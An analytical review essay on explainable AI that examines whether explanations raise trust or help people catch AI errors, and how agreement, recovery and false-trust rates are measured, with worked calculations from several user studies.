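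Explanations are more useful for exposing bad systems than for certifying good ones. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the example of an image classifier that identifies chocolate sauce by the spoons that often appear with it. An engineer who learns this from an explanation can expect the classifier to fail on sauce without a spoon. But dozens of explanations in which a model appears to use the right evidence would not establish that it will perform well, and Shen argues that people still need to try it out. The premise that understanding reveals trustworthiness therefore holds better for faulty systems, which are the ones that matter for safety.

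People also don't reliably adjust their trust to what they learn. Shen cites research on automation in which knowing why a system had made an error increased people's trust in it, even when the increase was unjustified. By contrast, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that plan from beliefs, desires and intentions, found that full explanations lowered trust in a trustworthy system. The argument works when the explanation is faithful and the reader knows the subject and is willing to change their mind, but its conclusion was about explanations in general.

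### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, examine a simpler claim, which they call the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." It leaves out whether the system deserves the trust. They quote a dozen papers that appear to endorse the hypothesis and several others that more cautiously refer to "appropriate" trust. The experiments they review had mixed results, and in some of them explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it.

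They suggest three reasons why an explanation may not increase trust. Someone who already trusts a system completely cannot trust it more. Someone who cannot follow an explanation, or cannot use it to evaluate the system, has no reason to change their mind. And an explanation may reveal a fault, in which case trust should fall. An engineer would count that fall in trust as a success, even though it is evidence against the hypothesis that explanations increase trust.

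*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) adds that an explanation can build trust only if the recipient can test it or ask an expert to. The provider also needs a reason to be truthful. People who deal with each other repeatedly have such a reason, but a bank may not have one when it rejects an applicant it never expects to see again.

Kästner and colleagues distinguish two motives for wanting trust. A company may want more people to use its product, whether or not the product is any good, while society wants people to trust technologies that are reliable. For society's purpose, they propose that designers aim for trustworthiness instead of trust. They define a system as trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. Trustworthiness can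 therefore vary from person to person. A new cancer detector might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist who has no insight into how it works. Jacovi and colleagues, by contrast, make trustworthiness depend on the system alone.

Explanations can help with the second condition by giving people grounds for their belief. An explanation could therefore make a system more trustworthy without changing anyone's attitude to it. Kästner and colleagues think designers should prioritize trustworthiness, partly because they have more control over it than over users' trust, which also depends on advertising, past experience and what friends think. There is also a moral reason, since a racist system for assessing defendants is likely to do more harm in court than a trustworthy one, whether or not the judge trusts either. Also, people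 who come to trust a faulty system may lose that trust when it fails.

The proposal gives designers a better target but does not resolve the hardest part of the problem. An explanation can make a system work properly only when a developer uses it to find and repair a fault. Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague, and they call for research into which explanations would justify a person's belief and under which conditions.

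### Whether trust undermines the use of explanations

Narayanan and Tan argue that even when an explanation gives someone good grounds to trust a system, that trust will get in the way of using later explanations well. For example, a doctor whose AI tool suggests and explains prescriptions has to examine each explanation critically to benefit from it, asking whether it makes sense for this patient. But on Narayanan and Tan's account, trusting the tool means being disposed to put questions about its reliability out of mind, which conflicts with examining its explanations critically.

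*Caveat usor* (2023) also argues that trust can take the form of an unquestioning attitude, and that people can have this attitude towards AI systems. Narayanan and Tan's argument concerns only the user's state of mind, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine can betray anyone. They accept that explanations would still have some uses, such as helping investigators trace a malfunction afterwards. But if their argument is right, a long run of reassuring explanations could leave the doctor inattentive when an explanation finally contains a warning.

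One response is to define trust differently. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the doctor can believe that the tool will keep its contract, accept the risk that it won't, and still check its suggestions. This removes the contradiction, but people often use such tools to save effort, and a doctor who checks every suggestion carefully saves little.

Another response is that questioning can come first and trust later, as when a doctor studies a tool's explanations during training and then questions the tool less. Ferrario and Loi are not persuaded. They say that even if explanations helped developers improve the tool before its release, it is the tests of the improved version that justify relying on it.

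The best reply is that different people can do the questioning and the trusting. Ferrario and Loi also treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, and they doubt that explanations do much to increase a user's justified trust, since a doctor who studies an explanation is monitoring the system. But patients rely on the doctor and the AI together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a patient has skin cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors of similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the most influential pixels lie far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist a reason to ignore the AI in this case. The patient can trust the pair because the dermatologist doesn't fully trust the AI. Narayanan and Tan likewise suggest that different parties do the trusting and the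 deliberating.

This reply resolves the contradiction, but it gives up the goal of trust for the person who reads the explanation. An explanation that merely reassured the dermatologist could make the dermatologist and the AI less reliable as a pair. The reply also makes the patient's trust depend on whether doctors who see explanations catch more of the AI's errors, which Ferrario and Loi acknowledge needs to be tested experimentally.

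### Tested performance as the ground of trust

A rival view is that people should trust a system because it has performed well in tests, whether or not anyone can explain it. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen also describes heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device. Rozario and Čevora compare AI systems to drugs, which regulators sometimes approve after clinical trials even though nobody knows how they work. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) adds that scientific conclusions always carry some risk of error, even when only humans are involved, so requiring full transparency before trusting an AI's outputs may be too demanding.

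Durán and Pozzi discuss a philosophical version of this view called computational reliabilism. It accepts that people cannot survey everything an algorithm does, but holds that they can have good reason to believe its outputs if there are signs that it is reliable. These signs include technical robustness and compatibility with established scientific practice in computing.

Shen gives an argument that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It starts from the idea of a contract, and treats trustworthiness as the probability that a model will keep one, given the evidence about its behaviour:

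$$P\left(S(f, T, D) = 1 \mid B\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $T$ is the set of tasks in the contract, and $D$ is the range of inputs that the model will meet. $S$ equals 1 if the model performs well enough on those tasks and inputs, and $B$ is the evidence. For example, a contract might require a model to detect 95% of the melanomas at a particular clinic, and the evidence might include its results on the clinic's past patients. Anyone who can run the model at will can gather such evidence without seeing inside it. Seeing inside is also not enough for complex systems. A programmer may trust a short program after reading it, but good practice requires tests for a long one.

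The main objection is that tests can miss faults that do not appear in the test data. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust based on performance is essentially trust in the evaluation. The test cases must resemble future cases, conditions must not change much over time, and the score must measure what the contract requires. Shen notes that developers of early medical models often tested them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. The newsgroup classifier described earlier failed in the same way on web pages, and explanations showed why.

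Shen recommends testing models on the tasks and data that users care about, and being pessimistic about anything untested. This is good advice, but suitable data may not exist before release. Even when testers can run a model on any input, they may not know which inputs to try. A tester could expose the wolf classifier's reliance on snow with photographs of huskies in snow, but would first have to suspect that snow mattered. Shen acknowledges much of this, and lists finding a model's limitations with little or no data among the advantages of explanation. Explanations can also help people notice that something is wrong before they know exactly what they want from the system. For instance, a reader might see that a model is unfair before deciding which definition of fairness it violates.

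An explanation can suggest where a system might have a fault, and testing can then establish whether the fault is there and how often it matters. Tests should therefore carry more weight than explanations when deciding whether to trust a finished system. Ferrario and Loi argue that it would be a mistake to consider an explainable model more reliable than an unexplainable one that had succeeded in many more cases, and more varied ones.

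### Contracts for explanation methods

People who use explanations as evidence also need to know what they can use each one for. In *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say*, Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023) propose that developers write a contract for each explanation method, stating when people can and cannot trust it. Some methods, for instance, provide "recourse", which tells people what they would have to change to get a different decision. Natarajan and colleagues say that people should not trust these methods to report errors in the model or identify the most important features. Another method, Anchors, approximates a model's predictions with simple rules, and people should not rely on it for recourse.

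Natarajan and colleagues argue that missing contracts also make criticism less useful. Critics have faulted both SHAP and counterfactuals for not giving users information they can act on, but Natarajan and colleagues reply that the inventors of these methods never made clear that this was their purpose. The reply is more convincing for SHAP than for counterfactuals, because Wachter and colleagues' own example of a counterfactual, about a refused loan, at least suggests that the applicant could act on it.

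A contract would make an explanation method testable in the same way as the system it explains. If a developer promised that a method would reveal when an image classifier relied on the background, researchers could check the promise with the planted-flaw test that Räuker and colleagues endorse. Such tests would also limit the regress that Durán and Pozzi describe, because the method's record would give people a reason to believe it without a further explanation. A bank that used a method whose contract covered only recourse could tell applicants how to qualify for a loan, but could not offer the same explanations as evidence that its model was sound.

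## Is explainable AI mainly built to win trust?

Critics often describe explainable AI as a way of getting people to accept AI systems. Biecek and Samek argue that researchers have neglected explanations that help people question a model. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues write that those who advocate trust as a measure of success are "people who want the models they build to be adopted".

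The charge that explainable AI is mainly built to win trust can be about motive, evaluation or effect. The first claim is that people build explanations to win acceptance. The second is that researchers judge explanations by whether people trust or like them, and seldom by whether people find errors with them. The third is that explanations raise trust more than they help people notice mistakes, whatever their designers wanted. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others, because a team could set out to catch errors, test its method with a satisfaction questionnaire and still make users too trusting.

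### Stated purposes

Davis and colleagues trace the link between explanation and trust to early recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Developers could debug these systems like any other program, but they lacked customers' confidence. So by 2000, researchers were testing which explanations made consumers more likely to accept a recommendation, and by 2006 others were writing about "trust-inducing interfaces".

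Explanations of this kind were built mainly to win trust. But Wick recorded that developers of expert systems had also used explanations for debugging. After a neural network won a major image recognition contest in 2012, researchers found that they could not say why such models worked so well. Davis and colleagues describe them as suddenly in the same position as the suspicious customer. The researchers developed new explanation methods largely to understand the models.

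In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. That phrase has become a common definition of the field, used for example in Brookings' *Explainability won’t save AI*. Users with appropriate trust would place very little of it in a faulty system, so the wording covers safety as well as trust. Afroogh and colleagues say that the programme made trust its central objective, but they also describe its primary goal as calibrating trust, which can mean lowering it.

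Jessica Newman, who wrote the Brookings article, compares DARPA's goals with those in a 2018 survey from the engineering institute IEEE and a policy briefing from the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences:

| Engineering (IEEE) | Deployment (DARPA) | Governance (Royal Society) |
|---|---|---|
| Justify results, for example by making sure they are not mistakes | Explain why the system did something, not just what it did | Give users confidence that the system is effective |
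| Control the system better by exposing its flaws | Describe its strengths and weaknesses | Guard against bias |
| Improve it, for example by filling gaps in its training data | Show users when they can rely on it | Comply with regulations and policies |
| Discover new knowledge about the world | Help people and machines work together | Give individuals a say in decisions |

Only one of these twelve goals, giving users confidence, is plainly about winning trust. At least four are about finding faults or limits: exposing flaws, filling gaps in the training data, describing weaknesses and guarding against bias.

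However, writers sometimes omit DARPA's word "appropriately". For example, the LIME paper has a sentence about getting humans to trust machine learning, which Visser and colleagues criticise as one-sided. But the explanations in that paper lowered trust in the wolf classifier, so the sentence is better evidence of how researchers present their methods than of what they want the methods to do.

Visser and colleagues trace the field's neglect of overreliance partly to a definition of trust that came from research on organisations. Under that definition, trust is a willingness to depend on another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" that party. A designer who aims for trust in this sense has no reason to help users watch for mistakes.

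Aiming for less trust would not solve the problem, because users would then reject more correct answers too. Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust as a separate attitude instead of the absence of trust. A person could then have high levels of both, and use a system eagerly while watching for its errors. They acknowledge that researchers have done little to test this idea.

Company guidelines can mix the two aims as well. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the German business software company SAP tells its designers that "Building trust is essential when designing AI-powered tools", but also that "XAI should help users avoid over trust and distrust" and that users must be able to step in and adjust decisions. SAP lists six types of explanation and their purposes, which include challenging a decision for five types and reassurance for four.

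Even a warning can be meant to win trust. SAP advises designers to disclose a system's known limitations, along with the company's ethical principles, "to build trust and support user agency". SAP also places distrust at one end of a scale and treats it as an error to avoid, whereas Visser and colleagues want designers to encourage distrust of wrong outputs.

### What researchers measure

Many researchers never test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested a test on people, such as "human evaluation" or "user interview". Suh and colleagues read these papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported some kind of study with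 people.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The search did not include "user study", a very common name for such a test. Other reviewers have found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, and 97 papers with user studies at a handful of computer science conferences, so 128 in the whole field over a decade seems too low. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search missed nine papers in ten, the share would still be only 7%.

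*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the subject. A third of the papers offered only convincing-looking examples as evidence. The share with user studies stayed at around 20% over the period, but papers that relied only on examples became less common.

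Tests without people can also favour plausibility, rewarding explanations that agree with people's beliefs just as Herman feared human subjects would. Nauta and colleagues found that 58% of the papers scored explanations numerically. The two properties that researchers scored most often were how fully an explanation accounts for the model's outputs and "coherence", which means agreement with what people already know or believe. Faithfulness came next. One way to score coherence is to grade a highlighted scan against an expert's outline of the tumour, a method Biecek and Samek criticised.

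When researchers do involve people, they measure many things besides trust. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, classified 97 papers with user studies from computer science conferences. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, did the same for 82 healthcare studies. A study can count towards several rows:

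| What the study measured | Rong and colleagues (97) | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues (82) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 44 | 33 |
| Trust | 31 | 30 |
| Satisfaction | 10 | 11 |
| How well people did the task with the AI | 20 | 23 |
| Whether people detected undesired behaviour in the model | 15 | No such category |

Understanding is the most common measure in both reviews, but it is often self-reported. In healthcare, 17 studies relied only on what people said they understood, and just two used questionnaires to test what people understood about how the model worked.

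Studies examine error detection much less often than trust. In the review by Rong and colleagues, about half as many studies examined undesired behaviour as examined trust, and some of the studies on undesired behaviour asked only how fair people thought a system was. Three of the 97 papers measured the detection of undesired behaviour together with trust or satisfaction.

In a review of healthcare studies, 23 studies compared people's answers with the correct ones, but only five of those also measured trust. None of the properties in the review measures how often people noticed that the model was wrong. Task accuracy is not a substitute, because it can rise when people accept more of the model's correct answers, even if they miss just as many of its errors.

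Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also list 15 studies that measured whether an explanation could make people accept a prediction, and only one that measured whether the explanation was faithful. Researchers can test faithfulness without human subjects and may have done so elsewhere, so the gap does not necessarily mean they neglected it. But it does show that in user studies, researchers often treat acceptance as a merit without asking whether people should have accepted the prediction.

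Some of the tests are also weak. Suh and colleagues report that in many papers, participants only said whether they thought something was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse one. Of the 128 papers with a human study, 13 omitted the number of participants.

Recent work still relies heavily on ratings. *MetaExplainer* (2025) asked 20 people about its system, which generates several kinds of explanation. More than 90% responded positively when asked whether it helped them build trust and satisfied their curiosity, but the results table counts neutral answers as satisfied. Only 67% were positive about whether it met their overall needs.

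*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a broader test, with separate questionnaires on satisfaction and trust and five tasks to complete with the explanation tool. At least 80% of participants succeeded at each task, which the researchers took as a sign that the tool was easy to use. Being able to use the tool doesn't mean that participants could catch the model's mistakes.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) calls satisfaction a direct measure "since the goal of explanations is to provide satisfaction to users". Few researchers state this goal openly, but anyone who tests an explanation only with a satisfaction questionnaire makes the same assumption.

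Most researchers do not test their explanations on people, so they do not judge them by trust. Those who do often measure trust but rarely measure error detection.

### Who uses explanations

The claim that explainable AI is mainly built to win trust has less support outside research. In interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, engineers debugging models were the main users of explanations. Data scientists whose organisations had not yet adopted explanation tools hoped to use them in much the same way, to learn why a model performed badly on certain inputs and whether changes in the incoming data would affect its results. One hoped that explanations would "narrow down where things are broken".

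Bhatt and colleagues also list eight explanation systems that organisations had put into use. Engineers read the explanations from five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators read those from the other three. None of the systems was for customers. The organisations compared explanation methods by mathematical criteria, such as faithfulness or how much of the output an explanation accounted for. The list does not include users' trust as a criterion for any of the systems.

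Organisations kept explanations from end users for several reasons. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others risked revealing private data. Explanations also often disagreed with experts' understanding, partly because they exposed non-causal patterns that the model had learned from the data. Companies had little reason to show such explanations to customers. Some organisations asked experts to review explanations before users saw them.

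Having experts review explanations before customers see them may protect customers from nonsense, but it may also remove the explanations that would have warned them. The explanations that pass are selected partly because they look reasonable to an expert. An organisation can therefore use explanations for safety internally and show customers a more reassuring selection, without anyone planning to mislead them.

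Newman, writing for Brookings, also concludes that organisations mainly pursue two engineering goals among those she compares, which are making sure that a system works and improving its performance. They neglect users' understanding and the wider effects on society. She thinks the field has done too little for users, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that explainable AI exists to win them over.

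Her main evidence is the study by Bhatt and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent support. She adds a 2020 study in which 20 design practitioners at IBM said that explanation techniques largely fell short of what users expected. The practitioners also had to weigh explanations against other goals, such as protecting proprietary data and keeping products smooth to use.

The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues have limits. About half the people they questioned about deployed explanations were researchers or engineers, and most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI. The interviews also date from 2019 or earlier, before chatbots gave the public explanations in prose. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, a September 2026 study that interviewed engineers and product owners at media organisations in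 several countries, still relies on Bhatt and colleagues' account of how engineers use explanations across industries.

Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 50 concerned explanations that help someone make a decision, 24 concerned judging what a system can do, three concerned improving a model and one concerned auditing it. The review covers studies with suitable participants, who were mostly medical staff, so it would miss engineers debugging a model on their own. But it suggests that researchers who study explanations with people mostly study a use that Bhatt and colleagues found less common in industry.

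The explanations that users do receive often do little to help them find faults. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. The review sorted the systems' explanations into seven levels. The lowest covered surface features of the input, and higher levels gave examples of success and failure, then diagnoses of why the system fails. Systems at the top let users explore and interact. Most of the 34 were at the lower levels. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that explainable AI has mainly benefited developers, although it was officially meant for end users.

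The claim that explainable AI is mainly built to win trust is wrong for the field as a whole. Engineers mostly want explanations so they can find faults, and the official goals include safety. The claim is much stronger for explanations that companies show to customers. For example, Davis and colleagues cite a proposal for home heating systems in which explanations would raise people's trust enough to stop them interfering with the controls.

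### Why motive does not settle effect

Explainable AI could win trust even if nobody built it for that purpose. A bank's engineers might build a chart of influential features to debug a credit model, then pass it on to loan officers, who find it reassuring. The engineers can compare the chart with thousands of other cases and retrain the model, but a loan officer sees one applicant at a time and may take the presence of a chart as a sign that someone has checked the result.

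Evaluation could also cause harm even when the motive is harmless. Davis and colleagues suspect that designers who optimise explanations for trust may raise it above the level that users would reach through experience with the system. They call this a form of "metric hacking", because the score improves while the system stays the same. Researchers who keep the version of an explanation with the highest trust ratings may select for this excess trust without noticing, much as Herman feared.

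Davis and colleagues do not show that this happens in practice, and an explanation that scores well for trust may still be useful. In one experiment they cite, people identified trees from pictures of leaves. Those who saw a model's suggestions with explanations did better than those who saw only the suggestions, and better than the model alone. Only experiments like this, which compare people's decisions with and without explanations, can settle the claim about effect. To show whether safety improved, researchers must also report separately what people did when the model was wrong.

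## How trust and error detection are measured, and when more trust lowers safety

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what they do. Both measures can rise while people catch fewer of a system's errors.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

A trust questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with a list of statements. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants rated twelve statements from 1 to 7 after each task. The statements included "I can trust the system" and "The system is dependable", as well as claims that the system was deceptive or harmful.

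*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, describes a study by McGrath and colleagues of a 12-item trust questionnaire and a three-item version of it. Scores on both changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But the review adds that a high or low score alone does not show good judgment. For example, a score of 6 out of 7 may be appropriate for a system that is almost always right but far too high for one that is right half the time.

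People may also rely heavily on a system they don't trust, as the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* did. Some researchers therefore observe behaviour and give people a stake in the result. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) combined rating questions with an investment game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to an AI. The points sent were tripled, and the AI decided how many to return. The number sent measured trust. The game involves real risk, but it tests whether people expect the AI to be generous, so someone who doubts its arithmetic could still send all 100 points.

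Studies of decision-making more often observe whether people follow the AI's advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure distinguishes right advice from wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same level of reliance can lead to very different levels of accuracy. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right, and a person accepts 75 of its answers and reverses the other 25. The person gets all 100 right if those 25 were the AI's errors, but only 50 right if the AI had answered all 25 correctly.

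Twenty of the 22 experiments, at least in part, asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This lets researchers distinguish people who took the AI's advice from people who had already reached the same answer. They can then count how often people gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI's was wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues mention two drawbacks of this method in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023). In many workplaces nobody makes a decision before the AI does, and people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it.

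### Measuring usefulness instead of trust

In 2020, Davis and colleagues proposed that researchers stop judging explanations by trust and instead measure how useful they are. Researchers would choose a task the explanation is supposed to help with, randomly assign participants to do it with or without the explanation, and compare the results. If the groups did equally well, the claim that the explanation was useful would fail. Where practical, researchers would also record how people did without the AI and how the AI did alone. Even with a helpful explanation, people might be less accurate than the AI alone, in which case automating the task might be better.

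The task used to test an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. To test explanations for debugging, Davis and colleagues suggest that researchers first agree on why a model made each of a set of mistakes, for instance because something in the picture hid the object. Participants would then try to identify the causes, with or without explanations. The proposal allows researchers to measure trust, but only in studies that follow people over time as they use a whole system in ordinary conditions. Davis and colleagues think trust should grow out of experience with a system that works.

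Designers who followed this advice would have less reason to make explanations reassuring. But a single score for usefulness can still reward blind acceptance of an AI that is usually right, so researchers also need to measure how often people accept its right and wrong answers separately.

### Agreement, recovery and false trust

The agreement rate, *g*, is the share of the AI's correct answers that people accept. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. With more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee recovery, because the person may choose another wrong one.

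*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses a third measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If people accept 100 answers and 30 are wrong, false trust is 30%. This is useful to anyone who has to act on the accepted answers. But Palod and colleagues warn that someone who judged every answer to be wrong would get the lowest false trust score while gaining nothing from the AI.

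False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can also fall while people accept more errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, which had 25 people in each group, the AI was right on half of the problems. Participants who saw only its answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw a rationale accepted 74.0% of the right ones and 58.0% of the wrong ones. False trust was lower with the rationale, at 43.9% compared with 47.3%, because acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues write that such explanations increased false trust, although by their own definition it fell while the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose.

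The false trust figure also depends on the AI's accuracy. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as the rationale group did, false trust would be about 4%, even though people would be no better at spotting errors.

### Grading the outcome or the strategy

A person can have good reason to accept an answer that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore distinguish two standards for appropriate reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer when the AI is expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise.

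Fok and Weld object that outcome grading depends on hindsight and luck. Suppose two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail, and an AI predicts that both applicants will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, following the AI's advice is graded as right in the first case and wrong in the second, although nobody could have told them apart. Or suppose a person is right 60% of the time at a task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure should accept the AI's answer, and under strategy grading this counts as the right choice even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

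Outcome grading can also overlook how well people perform. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let two people, Avery and Blake, always tell when it is right. Both accept its right answers and classify the other images themselves, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Avery gets 82% of all the images right (10% from the AI, plus 80% of the remaining 90%), while Blake gets 55% (10% plus half of the remaining 90%). Yet both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, since they accept every right answer and reject nearly every wrong one.

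Strategy grading needs an estimate of who is more likely to be right. If that estimate is based only on past performance, the best strategy is to defer to the same party every time. People can do better by recognising the kinds of case where that party often errs. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it is often wrong there. But people whose estimates are poor may do worse than if they always deferred. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best results possible from combining their own predictions with the AI's. The gap indicates how much of the available information they failed to use.

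Measuring calibrated reliance is closer to grading a user's strategy than to counting outcomes, because it concerns whether the system is likely to be right. Researchers still have to count outcomes to assess safety, because even a sensible strategy can let errors through.

### How the rates determine accuracy

The sum for Avery and Blake can be generalised. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy. The AI is right in a share *A* of cases, and people accept a share *g* of those answers. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *A*, and people correct a share *r* of those. The accuracy of the person and the AI together is therefore

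$$A \cdot g + (1 - A) \cdot r$$

For Avery, who accepts every right answer, this is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In their experiment, people solved visual puzzles with an AI that was right 60% of the time. One group saw a rationale with each answer, and its *g* was 0.842 and its *r* was 0.162. Another group saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option, and its *g* was 0.758 and its *r* was 0.375. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so these rates only illustrate how the formula works.

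At *A* = 0.60, the rationale gives 0.60 × 0.842 + 0.40 × 0.162, or 57.0%. The probabilities give 0.60 × 0.758 + 0.40 × 0.375, or 60.5%. The probabilities do better because the AI makes many errors and people correct more of them when shown probabilities than when shown the rationale.

A more accurate AI would change the result. Moving from probabilities to the rationale gains 0.084 in agreement, which counts whenever the AI is right, and loses 0.213 in recovery, which counts whenever it is wrong. The two displays break even when

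$$0.084\,A = 0.213\,(1 - A)$$

This gives *A* ≈ 0.72. Above that, the rationale produces more right answers on average, but people still correct fewer of the AI's errors:

| AI's accuracy | Joint accuracy, rationale | Joint accuracy, probabilities | AI errors corrected per 1,000 answers, rationale | AI errors corrected per 1,000 answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 60.5% | 65 | 150 |
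| 72% | 65.2% | 65.1% | 45 | 105 |
| 95% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 8 | 19 |

The calculation assumes that *g* and *r* don't change with the AI's accuracy, but they may. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to rely too much on highly accurate automation and relied too little on less accurate automation. If that happened here, the true break-even point could be higher or lower. The displays involve a trade-off only when one has the better agreement rate and the other has the better recovery rate. When Cohen and colleagues used logic questions instead of puzzles, the rationale did better on both.

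A larger experiment shows how average accuracy can improve without better error detection. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, with an explanation for each of the three verdicts. Joint accuracy was 61.8% with the plain display and 66.9% with the fullest one. The agreement rate was also higher with the fullest display (77.4% compared with 67.8%), but the recovery rate was lower (35.4% compared with 43.8%). Across the four displays tested, people's responses to right advice differed significantly, but their responses to wrong advice did not.

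### The case for raising trust

Every group in Mishra and colleagues' experiment did worse than the AI alone. If participants had accepted every verdict, they would have been right 75% of the time. Instead, they overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. Under these conditions, someone who wants fewer mistakes overall has a good reason to raise trust.

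*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it correctly contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own right answer in 80% of cases. Correct contradictions made up 21% of all cases and wrong ones 13%. In 100 cases, then, people would miss about 14 chances to correct their own mistakes through underreliance and give up about three right answers through overreliance.

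Berger and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem, without having to persuade anyone, by having a person and an AI answer independently. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But people again caught fewer of the AI's errors, with the tiebreaker rejecting its wrong answers in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received its advice.

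The argument for trust becomes stronger as the AI becomes more accurate. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people caught its errors and rejected its right answers at the same rates as the rationale group in the puzzle experiment, they would correct 8 errors in every 1,000 answers and reject 150 right ones. If those answers were warnings of a dangerous infection, doctors' distrust would put many more patients at risk than it saved. Underreliance on such a reliable system is a safety problem, and an explanation that led doctors to act on more of its right warnings could save lives even if they learned nothing about how the system worked.

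### When the aims conflict

The trust aim and the safety aim conflict when the explanation that makes people accept more right answers also makes them correct fewer wrong ones. Average accuracy does not settle which explanation to use, because it treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose that an uncorrected AI error costs ten times as much as a rejected right answer. For the puzzle experiment, the break-even condition becomes

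$$0.084\,A = 10 \times 0.213\,(1 - A)$$

and *A* rises to about 0.96. At any accuracy between 0.72 and 0.96, the rationale produces more right answers and the probabilities do less damage. A designer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the rationale, and might do so for a system that controls medicine doses or approves repairs to aircraft.

More trust can also improve safety when wrongly rejecting an AI's advice does more harm than wrongly accepting it. For example, if an AI flags possible cancers, rejecting a correct flag may mean a missed cancer, while accepting a wrong one may mean only another scan. Designers therefore have to work out what harm each kind of mistake would do before they decide how persuasive an explanation should be.

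The conflict is sharper for a moderately accurate system, which is right often enough for people to get used to accepting its answers but still makes many errors that they need to catch. In the puzzle example, if the system were below the break-even point of 0.72, a designer who chose the rationale because people accepted more of the AI's right answers would lower both average accuracy and error detection.

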